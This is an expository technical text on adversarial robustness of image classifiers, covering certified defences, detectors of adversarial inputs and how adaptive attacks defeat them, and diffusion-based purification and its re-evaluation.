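Papers on robust training usually compare a new model with earlier robust ones, which hides how much clean accuracy they all lose. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The last two columns of the table give the mean loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an ordinary network of the same or a related architecture.

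| Images and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 |

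Bunzel found no published result for a normally trained model of the same architecture for 94 models, and used a related architecture instead. The column of exact matches avoids this problem but covers only 10 of the 38 models on CIFAR-100. The averages also include many old models, and the best recent ones lose less accuracy. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 mislabels 6.3 percent of clean images, compared with 4 percent for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and 0.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier Bunzel lists.

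Combining an accurate network with a robust one can recover some of the lost clean accuracy. MixedNUTS does this by blending the two networks' outputs. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists it at 83.1 percent accuracy on clean images and 41.8 percent under attack. That is almost eight points higher than the leader on clean images and less than one point lower under attack.

### Changes the model did not train on

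These scores apply to only one norm and one budget. In the example with 26 features, the best model for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25 uses only the strong feature. An adversary with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 can shift that feature by the full 0.5 and reduce the model's accuracy to 79.8 percent. The standard classifier, which spreads its weight over all the features, keeps 93.6 percent against the same adversary, so training for the wrong norm is worse in this case than no robust training.

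Real networks show losses too. *Auto-ART* (2026), a tool for automated robustness tests, reports a mean gap of 23.5 points when ten models from the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ leaderboard are tested against the worst of several norms. The figure is only a rough guide, because the paper's top ten omits the models that led the leaderboard at the time, but it is consistent with Gilmer and colleagues' test on handwritten digits. A designer who expects several kinds of change has to train on all of them and test each one.

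### From failed attacks to proofs

A better attack could lower the record robust accuracy of 73.7 percent. A certificate is a proof that the model's label cannot change within a stated distance of an input. Brau and colleagues define certified robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate covering the whole budget. This share is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound.

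A network may be robust even if no one can prove it, and a proven guarantee may be too small to matter. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the distance from any input to the decision boundary, so every prediction has an exact certificate, but those distances may all be tiny.

An exact answer is hard to compute for ordinary deep networks. The common activation function ReLU returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear. A solver can translate the network and the budget into constraints and search for a point where the label changes. Deciding whether such a point exists is NP-complete, and the solver's running time can become impractical as the network gets larger. Practical methods give a weaker answer, in that they never certify an unsafe input but may fail to certify a safe one.

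### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with the range of values each input may take and works out, layer by layer, the range each unit may take. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),$$

and a score of $h_1 - h_2$, positive for the correct class. At $(0.6, 0.3)$ the hidden values are 0.9 and 0.6 and the score is 0.3. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, $h_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1.2 and $h_2$ between 0.5 and 0.7. The score is therefore at least $0.6 - 0.7 = -0.1$, which proves nothing.

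The input is in fact safe. The two extremes cannot occur together, because $h_1$ is smallest when $x_1$ is low and $h_2$ is largest when $x_1$ is high. Both units are active throughout the permitted region, so the score is $x_1 - x_2$ and never drops below 0.1. Using ranges alone, we can certify this input only up to a budget of 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15. In a deep network, this looseness in the bounds accumulates over many layers. Tighter methods track how each unit depends on the inputs, using linear upper and lower bounds instead of plain ranges, but they take more computation.

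A designer can also train the network to minimise an upper bound on its worst-case loss. Adversarial training underestimates that loss, whereas this method overestimates it, so a low enough bound proves that no allowed attack succeeds. However, training this way reduces accuracy. One example is a small network from 2020 on RobustBench, trained with a bound-propagation method called CROWN-IBP. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its provable robust accuracy is 32.24 percent and its accuracy under the best attack is 32.64 percent, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point. But its clean accuracy is only 44.7 percent. The leading adversarially trained model appears to have more than twice the robust accuracy, though this has not been proved.

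### Networks with a limited slope

A different approach limits how fast the network's output can change anywhere. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ never moves the output by more than $Kr$. For $\ell_2$ distances, the theorem that Brau and colleagues present certifies the radius

$$\frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{\sqrt{2}\,K},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest class scores. If the scores are 5, 4 and 1 and $K = 1$, the label cannot change within $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. One pass through the network provides both the prediction and the proof. Multiplying every score by 10 gains nothing, because it also multiplies $K$ by 10.

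The network's Lipschitz constant $K$ is hard to determine. The product of the layers' constants is always a valid upper bound, but it may be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but the second layer undoes the first, so the true constant is 1. Designers avoid this overestimate by building layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them.

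This requirement severely restricts the architecture. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a filter only shifts the picture and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore drops convolutions, moves parts of the features sideways and up or down by one position, and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from being made larger. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion parameters, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 is up to eight points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

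### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no special architecture. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise $\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ to each, classifies them with a base classifier $f$, and returns the most common label. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved the exact radius within which changing the input cannot change the returned label.

With two classes, let $p > \tfrac12$ be the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy of $x$ the winning label. An adversary who adds $\delta$ to the input shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$, and the proof must bound how far this probability can fall as a result. The proof assumes nothing about $f$ except $p$, so it has to allow for the worst set of points that $f$ could give the winning label.

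By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, the worst such set is a half-space that faces away from the shift:

$$\{z : \delta\cdot(z - x) \leq \sigma\|\delta\|_2\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\}.$$

Its boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, which gives it probability $p$ before the shift. A shift of length $\|\delta\|_2$ brings the centre of the cloud that much closer to the boundary, and the probability falls to

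$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

The label keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which means that

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.326$ and the radius is 1.16. With more than two classes, the radius is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most likely class and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most likely.

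No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about $f$, because a linear classifier's boundary lies at exactly this distance. For example, with weights $(2, -1)$ and the input $(0.6, 0.3)$, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ leaves the label unchanged 79 percent of the time. The formula then gives a radius of 0.40, which is the true distance to the boundary.

The operator cannot compute $p$ exactly, so they estimate it by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, then with 99.9 percent confidence $p$ is at least 0.9931, and the certified radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the radius rises only to 1.91. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture, and a standard deviation of 0.5 is heavy noise on a scale from 0 to 1. Designers therefore train the base classifier on noisy images.

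Smoothing scaled to large images early on. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of ImageNet test images at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. In 2022 a team that included Carlini and Tramèr raised this to 71 percent by using a generative model to remove most of the noise before classifying. The advantage of Lipschitz networks is that their proofs are certain and take one forward pass.

### What a certificate leaves open

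A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues note that if the model confidently labels a cat as a dog, the proof guarantees only that it will do the same for all similar pictures. Certified accuracy counts such cases as failures because the test images have known labels. An operator has no labels for incoming images, so they see only the radius.

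The proof also does not show that the model's answer is correct for the altered image. If a change within the radius turns a picture of a horse into one that people see as a deer, as happened to some images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, a model certified to keep answering "horse" is wrong about the new picture.

The guarantee also depends on the norm. On CIFAR-10, the $\ell_2$ radius of 1.16 from the smoothing example covers a change of only about 5/255 if every value changes equally. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size has about 150,000 values, and changing each by a single step of 1/255 exceeds an $\ell_2$ radius of 1. Cropping, rotating or filming a picture changes it by far more than any of these radii.

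## Detecting and rejecting adversarial inputs

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and decides, for each input, whether to accept the classifier's answer. The only loss of accuracy on clean inputs comes from those the detector rejects by mistake. Many detectors stop nearly every attack by an adversary who doesn't know they exist, but few have remained effective against an adversary who knows about them.

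### Building a detector

The procedure has four steps.

1. The designer chooses a signal, a number $s(x)$ that tends to be higher for altered inputs than for clean ones.
2. The designer fits the signal to data, for example by computing the network's average internal activations for each class.
3. The designer sets a threshold $\tau$ using clean images that played no part in the fitting. With 2,000 such images and a target of 1 percent false alarms, $\tau$ goes just below the 20th highest score.
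4. The operator decides what happens to inputs that score above $\tau$.

The response to a flagged input depends on the application. A mail service can hold a message for a person to read, and an online service can pass the input to a slower model or block the account. A car's vision system cannot reject every difficult frame, because the car still has to act on something. If there is no penalty for a rejected input, the adversary can try again. If a detector catches 95 percent of attacks, an adversary who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one past it.

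### What detectors measure

The simplest signal is the classifier's own confidence, but adversarial examples often produce confident mistakes. Most detectors therefore look inside the network. Its last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, $h(x)$, and images of the same class usually end up close together. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a detector by Feinman and colleagues that measures how crowded the neighbourhood of $h(x)$ is:

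$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $t$ is the label the network gives $x$, $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label, and $\sigma$ determines how close a training image must be to $x$ to count toward $K(x)$. If the network labels $x$ a cat, a low $K(x)$ means that its activations for $x$ don't resemble its activations for the training images of cats.

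A related signal, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far $h(x)$ is from the class average in units of the usual spread. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 1 within the class and another has 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. An input that is off by 0.5 in both has a distance of 5.02, almost all of it from the second activation. An input that is off by 2 in the first alone has a distance of only 2.

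Other detectors simplify the input, for example by smoothing the picture or rounding its colours to fewer levels, and check whether the network's answer changes. With 8 levels instead of 256, neighbouring levels are about 36 steps apart, so a change of eight steps alters the rounded value only about 22 percent of the time. Rounding therefore removes most of the perturbation, and the network may return to the answer it gave for the unaltered picture. But an adversary who knows about the rounding can target values near a rounding boundary, where a change of a few steps shifts the rounded value by about 36.

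A detector can also randomise the network instead of simplifying the image. Dropout switches off a random selection of units on each pass, and Feinman and colleagues' second detector measures how much the output probabilities vary over about 30 passes. It takes the average squared length of the output vectors and subtracts the squared length of their average. The result is zero if every pass gives $(0.9, 0.1)$, and 0.5 if half give $(1, 0)$ and half give $(0, 1)$. Carlini and Wagner used a threshold of 0.02.

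A batch test compares a group of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones. It measures the difference between the two groups, then pools the inputs, randomly reassigns them to two groups many times, and measures the difference again each time. If the original difference is larger than 95 percent of the reshuffled ones, the test raises an alarm. When all the inputs are clean and come from the same source as the reference set, the test raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time. An alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify which inputs were altered.

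These signals can work with clean data alone, although designers often use known attacks to choose the settings. Another approach does need examples of attacks: training a second classifier to tell clean inputs from altered ones, using either the pixels or the first network's activations. This classifier may learn patterns specific to one attack instead of a property that all attacks share, as happened to the model in the 26-feature example that was fitted to a recorded attack.

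### Error rates when attacks are rare

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects, and its false-negative rate is the share of attacks it accepts. Raising the threshold for rejection lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate. An operator can't predict from these rates alone how many alarms will be real, because that also depends on how common attacks are.

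Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95 percent of attacks and rejects 1 percent of clean inputs. A million inputs would give these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94 percent, are real. If a person needs a minute to check each alarm, checking them all takes 168 hours. For half of the alarms to be real with the detection rate still at 95 percent, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 percent. Such a low rate is difficult to measure because a detector with that rate would raise about one false alarm on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, too few to distinguish it from a detector with three times the false-positive rate.

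Many papers summarise a detector with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false-positive rate. Suppose one detector scores 60 percent of attacks above every clean input and scores the other 40 percent no differently from clean inputs. Its AUC is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, and at a false-positive rate of 1 percent it catches about 60 percent of attacks. Another detector scores every attack above 80 percent of clean inputs but below the rest. Its AUC is also 0.8, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent it catches no attacks. An operator who can tolerate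 only a few false alarms therefore needs to know the detection rate at low false-positive rates.

### Ten detectors and an adversary who knew about them

Carlini and Wagner collected ten detectors from seven recent papers and tested each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both. They considered three adversaries. The first didn't know about the detector and attacked only the classifier. The second knew everything about both. The third knew the type of detector and its training procedure, but didn't have its parameters or exact training data. All three used Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack on the logits.

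Six of the ten detectors were significantly weaker than their designers had believed, even against the first adversary. Several had done well only because the original tests used weak attacks. For example, a network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input detected 99 percent of adversarial examples from two simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the stronger attack, it detected 81 percent and rejected 28 percent of clean images.

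The table gives results for six of the detectors. The last column gives the average $\ell_2$ length of the successful changes, first without the detector and then with it.

| Signal and images | Attack that ignores the detector | Attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier, MNIST | Catches 98.5% | Fails every time; 2.05 rises to 2.26 |
| Second network reading pixels, MNIST | Catches 98% | Fails every time; 2.05 rises to 2.31 |
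| Second network reading activations, CIFAR-10 | Catches 81%, with 28% false alarms | Fails; 0.169 rises to 0.227 |
| Density of activations, MNIST | Works | Fails; 2.05 rises to 3.81 |
| Batch test on average features, CIFAR-10 | Finds nothing, even in 10,000 images | Not needed |
| Disagreement under dropout, both | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Still catches 60% at first; fails against a revised attack |

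Disagreement under dropout held up best. It was the only signal in the table that worked well on CIFAR-10 against the unaware adversary, and the first attack aimed at it mostly failed. Carlini and Wagner traced that failure to their attack's objective, which combined the detector's score with the classifier's logits. The score came from probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single weighting of the terms worked throughout the search. They wrote a new objective and defeated this detector as well.

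Some detection signals depended on quirks of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial digits made unusually heavy use of the last principal components, the directions in which ordinary images vary least. In MNIST, those directions consist largely of border pixels, which are almost always black in real digits, and the attack had brightened them slightly. An adversary can evade this detector just by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

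Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training images in half, trained a classifier with an extra "adversarial" class on each half, and attacked one of the two models. The resulting images fooled the other model 98 percent of the time, the same as without the defence, and the average change to an image was only 4 percent larger.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

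An adversary who knows about the detector adds a term for it to the objective:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\Big[\max\big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\,0\big) + \max\big(s(x+\delta)-\tau,\,0\big)\Big].$$

This is Carlini and Wagner's earlier objective, aimed at a target class $t$, with a second term in the brackets that falls to zero when the suspicion score $s$ drops to the threshold. They used an objective of this form against the density detector. They first found an image that fooled the classifier, then modified it to reduce the suspicion score.

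The extra condition can force the adversary to make a larger change to the input. In the two-feature model, changing each feature by 0.3 brings the input $(0.6, 0.3)$ to the boundary. If a detector rejects every score between $-0.3$ and $0.3$, the adversary has to change each feature by 0.4 to reach a score of $-0.3$.

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe a more general tension between doing damage and staying hidden. They studied training data poisoned with extra points, not inputs to a fixed model. The most damaging points lay far from all the others, and simple outlier tests could find them. Frederickson and colleagues therefore changed the attacker's objective from $W$, the damage, to

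$$W - \phi\,\Lambda(x_c),$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how much the poisoned point $x_c$ stands out and $\phi$ is the weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. On an artificial data set with 50 honest points, one poisoned point reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 96.1 to 87.8 percent. When the defender discarded points too far from their nearest neighbour, the best attack that stayed within the limit reduced it only to about 94 percent.

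On MNIST, evading the density detector required changes almost twice as large as fooling the classifier alone, and people could begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density score than the original in 80 percent of cases, so the attack made the image look more typical even though it wasn't designed to do so. If a detector relies on the classifier's confidence, pushing an input further past the decision boundary can even make it less suspicious, because the classifier becomes more confident. A detector therefore makes attacks harder only if the changes that cause the error also make the input more likely to be flagged.

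### Three detectors from 2026

Recent papers usually include an attack that takes the detector into account. The question now is whether that attack was strong enough.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) improves the batch test by comparing two properties that an average can miss: how widely the activations are spread across the batch, and how much each image's activations vary when the detector adds random noise to the image. Against an ordinary PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of ten altered images. When the attack also minimised the test's score, the test still flagged 81.8 percent of batches of ten and all batches of 50.

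That attack was weak. It took only five steps, each a fifth of the budget, so it could reach the edge of the permitted region only if every step went the same way. When Zhou and colleagues ran a 200-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the share of 50-image batches that USAD flagged fell to 44.8 percent. A competing detector that judges images one at a time caught none. USAD's result may still be too favourable, because the attack kept the weights of its terms fixed instead of searching for the best ones. Its changes also averaged only 0.072 in $\ell_2$ length, far below the 0.87 that a budget of 4/255 allows.

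An adversary can also hide altered images among clean ones. With a budget of 8/255 and no attempt to fool the test, Zhou and colleagues measured how often it raised an alarm:

| Share of altered images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 4.4% (no altered images) | 6.1% | 6.7% |

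The test is designed to raise an alarm on up to 5 percent of clean batches, and it barely does better than chance when only 1 or 2 percent of the images are altered. According to Zhou and colleagues' analysis, halving the share of altered images requires about four times as much data. Larger batches stop helping once they are much larger than the reference set, which here had 100 images. The test would be useless against one attack in 10,000 inputs. It is better suited to detecting a sudden surge of attacks, provided the operator can tolerate the false alarms. A service that tests inputs in batches of 50 would run 20,000 tests per million inputs and could get 1,000 false alarms. The real number might be higher, because ordinary traffic changes over time. On a newer collection of clean photographs of the same ten classes, the two parts of the test raised false alarms on 7.8 and 9.8 percent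 of batches.

A detector that uses one network's activations stops working when the operator replaces that network. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this by keeping the part of the detector that has learned how activations at four depths of the network relate to one another, and training a small adapter for the new network. In tests on three image collections, with attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector, it had an average AUC of 0.877, but its detection accuracy at the fixed threshold was only 70.8 percent.

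The attack results suggest that the detector performs worse than measured. A one-step attack reduced the AUC to 0.836, whereas 20 steps left it at 0.874 and 100 steps at 0.912. A longer search should do at least as well as a single step, so the longer attacks probably used the wrong objective. It added the classifier's loss to a term for evading the detector, with equal weights. The classifier's loss can grow without limit, so the attack could keep increasing the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer instead of evading the detector. Carlini and Wagner's objective avoids this by giving no further reward once the classifier is wrong. GraphRectify also uses reference activations from the old network but excludes them from gradient calculations. If the attack excluded them too, it missed one of the ways the image affects the detector's score.

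In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) ran a stronger test on another detector. They keep an ordinary classifier and train a copy of it, the verifier, on attacks that try to fool both networks. The system rejects an input when the verifier's probability for the classifier's label falls below that class's threshold. The training attacks also imitate activation patterns typical of the target class, called signatures.

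The attack on CIFAR-10 used an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 80 steps. At a false alarm rate of 5.6 percent on clean images, the verifier missed 57.2 percent of the successful adversarial examples. Two other attack procedures gave nearly the same figure, so the result probably doesn't depend on one badly tuned search. Four older kinds of detector, based on confidence or activations, missed 97 to 100 percent when the attack targeted them. The verifier's AUC of 79 percent overstates how well it would work in use, since at a false alarm rate of 1 percent it caught only 21.5 percent of attacks.

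The improvement came from training on attacks that took the verifier into account. In one run, leaving out that training raised the share of attacks that got through from 53.8 to 99.8 percent. Removing the signatures lowered the share of attacks that got past the verifier from 57.2 to 51.1 percent, but it also made the verifier less accurate on clean images. The protection also depended on the norm, and an attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 got past the verifier 95.6 percent of the time.

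Even the 57.2 percent probably understates the danger, because each attack had to produce a particular wrong label, and a real adversary might accept any of the nine. The classifier is right on 93 percent of clean images, and at least 96 percent of the attacks fooled it. The system's robust accuracy with detection is therefore at most about 42 percent. As a rough comparison, an adversarially trained network of similar size reaches about 50 percent under the same budget without rejecting anything. The system does better on clean images, accepting and correctly labelling at least 87 percent, compared with 81 percent for the robust network. Tramèr has argued more generally that strong detection results imply robust classifiers, and a verifier trained on attacks is itself close to a robust classifier.

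### Watching a user's queries

An adversary with only partial access may send hundreds of slightly different images before one succeeds. A defender can detect the attack by comparing these queries, even if each looks harmless on its own. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, any two queries in an attack on a CIFAR-10 image are at most 3.5 apart in $\ell_2$ distance, while two unrelated photographs are typically around 20 apart.

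Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a detector based on this idea in 2019. It stores a short numerical summary of every query each user makes, produced by a network trained to give similar summaries to slightly altered copies of the same picture. For each new query, the detector computes the average distance to the nearest neighbours in that user's history. If the distance is too small, the operator can block the account. USAD's batch test compares a group of inputs with clean data rather than with one another.

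A service that receives 1,800 queries a minute gets about 2.6 million a day, and storing a one-kilobyte summary of each takes only 2.6 gigabytes. But the service has to search these summaries whenever a new query arrives, and it has to keep records derived from its users' pictures. Honest users also send near-duplicates, such as frames of a video or several shots of the same scene, so a strict threshold will block some of their queries.

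Keeping a separate history for each user makes the search faster but lets an adversary spread queries over several accounts. If an account can send 49 similar images before the detector reacts, an attack of 616 queries, the average for Square Attack on ResNet-50 under its $\ell_2$ budget, needs 13 accounts. A history shared by all users prevents this but increases the number of innocent matches. Some attacks finish before the detector can react in either case. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries on the same undefended network. An adversary who builds the image on a surrogate, or who has the model's parameters, may need only one query.

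Adversaries can also disguise their queries. Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner described how an attacker could crop, rotate or otherwise transform each query so that the queries no longer looked alike but the answers remained useful. In 2023, Feng, Hooda and colleagues described an attacker who uses the detector's reactions to test queries to learn how different two images must be to avoid an alarm, then chooses steps and probes that stay that far apart. Against several recent detectors of this kind, the method raised the success rate of existing attacks from almost 0 to almost 100 percent on multiple image collections. An operator can hide the detector's reactions by waiting before blocking an account, but the attack can continue in the meantime.

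## Correcting an input instead of rejecting it

If an attacker alters a stop sign and a car's vision system rejects the image, the car will not stop where it should. Stopping at every rejected sign is no safer, because the sign might have been a speed limit. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) use this case in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* to argue that some systems have to recover the original label. Correction makes sense when rejecting an input would cause serious problems or nobody can take over in time.

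### Compressing and smoothing

The simplest correction is to apply a fixed transformation to every input and classify the result. The transformation can be JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; blurring, which averages each pixel with its neighbours; or a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Compression and blurring take almost no computation, and an autoencoder adds one forward pass. All three also remove detail from clean images, which lowers accuracy on them.

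These transformations often fail to recover the original label. Morimoto and colleagues cite tests on CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a classifier. Depending on the attack, JPEG compression recovered the label for 0 to 40 percent of the images, blurring for 27 to 32 percent, and an autoencoder for 45 to 73 percent.

An adversary who knows about the transformation can attack more effectively. Compression involves rounding, so a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a method from 2018, gets around this by running the real transformation forwards but computing the gradient as if the transformation had returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this works well against filters and JPEG compression because they barely alter a clean image,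 so a transformation this gentle is easy to attack in the same way.

### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used such a model to clean suspect images, a method they called DiffPure.

1. The operator adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to the input $x_a$, which gives $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$.
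2. The diffusion model removes the noise step by step, drawing new random numbers each time.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

The setting $t^*$, between 0 and 1, determines how much noise the operator adds. Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$ for CIFAR-10. With a common noise schedule, this makes $\sqrt{\alpha}$ about 0.95 and the standard deviation of the noise about 0.32, for pixel values between $-1$ and 1. On that scale, a budget of 8/255 is 0.063, so the standard deviation is about five times the largest change the adversary can make to any value.

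Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but too much noise hides what the picture shows. Clean accuracy fell from 91.0 percent to 89.0 percent when the noise increased from $t^* = 0.075$ to 0.1, compared with about 96 percent for an ordinary network of the same architecture. The method is also slow, taking 10.56 seconds to purify and classify a CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor, compared with 0.055 seconds for classification alone. At that rate, the 10,000 test images would take 29 hours instead of nine minutes.

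The method is attractive because it needs no retraining and makes no assumption about the attack. On 512 test images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.6 percent. On the same images, the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra real images scored 65.2 percent. Purification also seemed to work against other kinds of changes. With a different classifier, it scored 70.9 percent under an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 and 55.0 percent against slight spatial distortions, while a network adversarially trained for $\ell_\infty$ changes scored 19.2 and 4.8 percent.

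### How better attacks lowered the estimate

To attack the whole system, an adversary needs the gradient through all the denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation. This method needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

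In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so they could backpropagate through it directly. *ADBM* (2024) computes the gradient of the full process, recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them all.

The other obstacle is that the purifier is random and returns a different picture each time, so a gradient from one run may not help much against the next. Attacks therefore average the gradient over several runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). The table shows how the estimates for DiffPure changed on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

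| Evaluation | Attack | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Shortened process | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Shortened process | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with EOT | Full process | 45.8% |

DiffPure had appeared to be about five points better than adversarial training, but its revised robust accuracy is about 17 points below the 63.4 percent that RobustBench lists for an adversarially trained network of the same size. The robust accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell further, from 75.6 percent under BPDA to 24.1 percent when Lee and Kim used gradients from a shortened version of the purification process.

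*ADBM* also gives reason to doubt that the long computation is needed. With a different sampling method, a single denoising step gave a robust accuracy of 41.4 percent and a clean accuracy of 91.8 percent. The original 100 steps gave 45.8 and 90.5 percent, a gain of about four points in robust accuracy.

Thorough tests take a lot of computation. Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 iterations, with 20 random runs per iteration. Against a purifier with 100 denoising steps, that would take 400,000 forward and backward passes through the diffusion model for a single image. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that gradients through such a long chain can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. A research team may only have enough computing power for a weak attack, so the defence looks strong.

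### Does purification remove the perturbation?

Nie and colleagues reported that purified images match the clean originals. But Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals, increasing the average $\ell_2$ distance from 1.08 to 3.64.

Most of the added distance comes from the purifier's own random numbers. When Liu and Wei kept these fixed and purified many slightly altered copies of an image, the spread of the copies shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. With new random numbers each time, it grew to 3.28. Shrinking the differences between nearby images protects the classifier because less of the adversary's change reaches it. The randomness also helps by making the right direction of attack hard to find.

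*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) separates the two effects by giving the adversary the random numbers in advance. Liu and Wei report that robust accuracy then falls to 16.8 percent. The usual threat model lets the defender draw new random numbers that the adversary cannot know, so this figure does not apply to it. The gap between 17 and 46 percent is real protection if no single altered image fools the purifier on most draws, but not if such images exist and PGD failed to find them. Liu and Wei lean towards the second explanation and argue that averaging over runs does not remove the problem.

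The original paper contained signs of this. When Nie and colleagues made the denoising steps deterministic, robust accuracy was only 39.9 percent. They also argued that misleading gradients did not explain DiffPure's success, because it kept 85.4 percent accuracy against Square Attack, which uses no gradients. But Square Attack decides whether to keep a change by comparing scores from successive queries, so random variation in the scores misleads it too.

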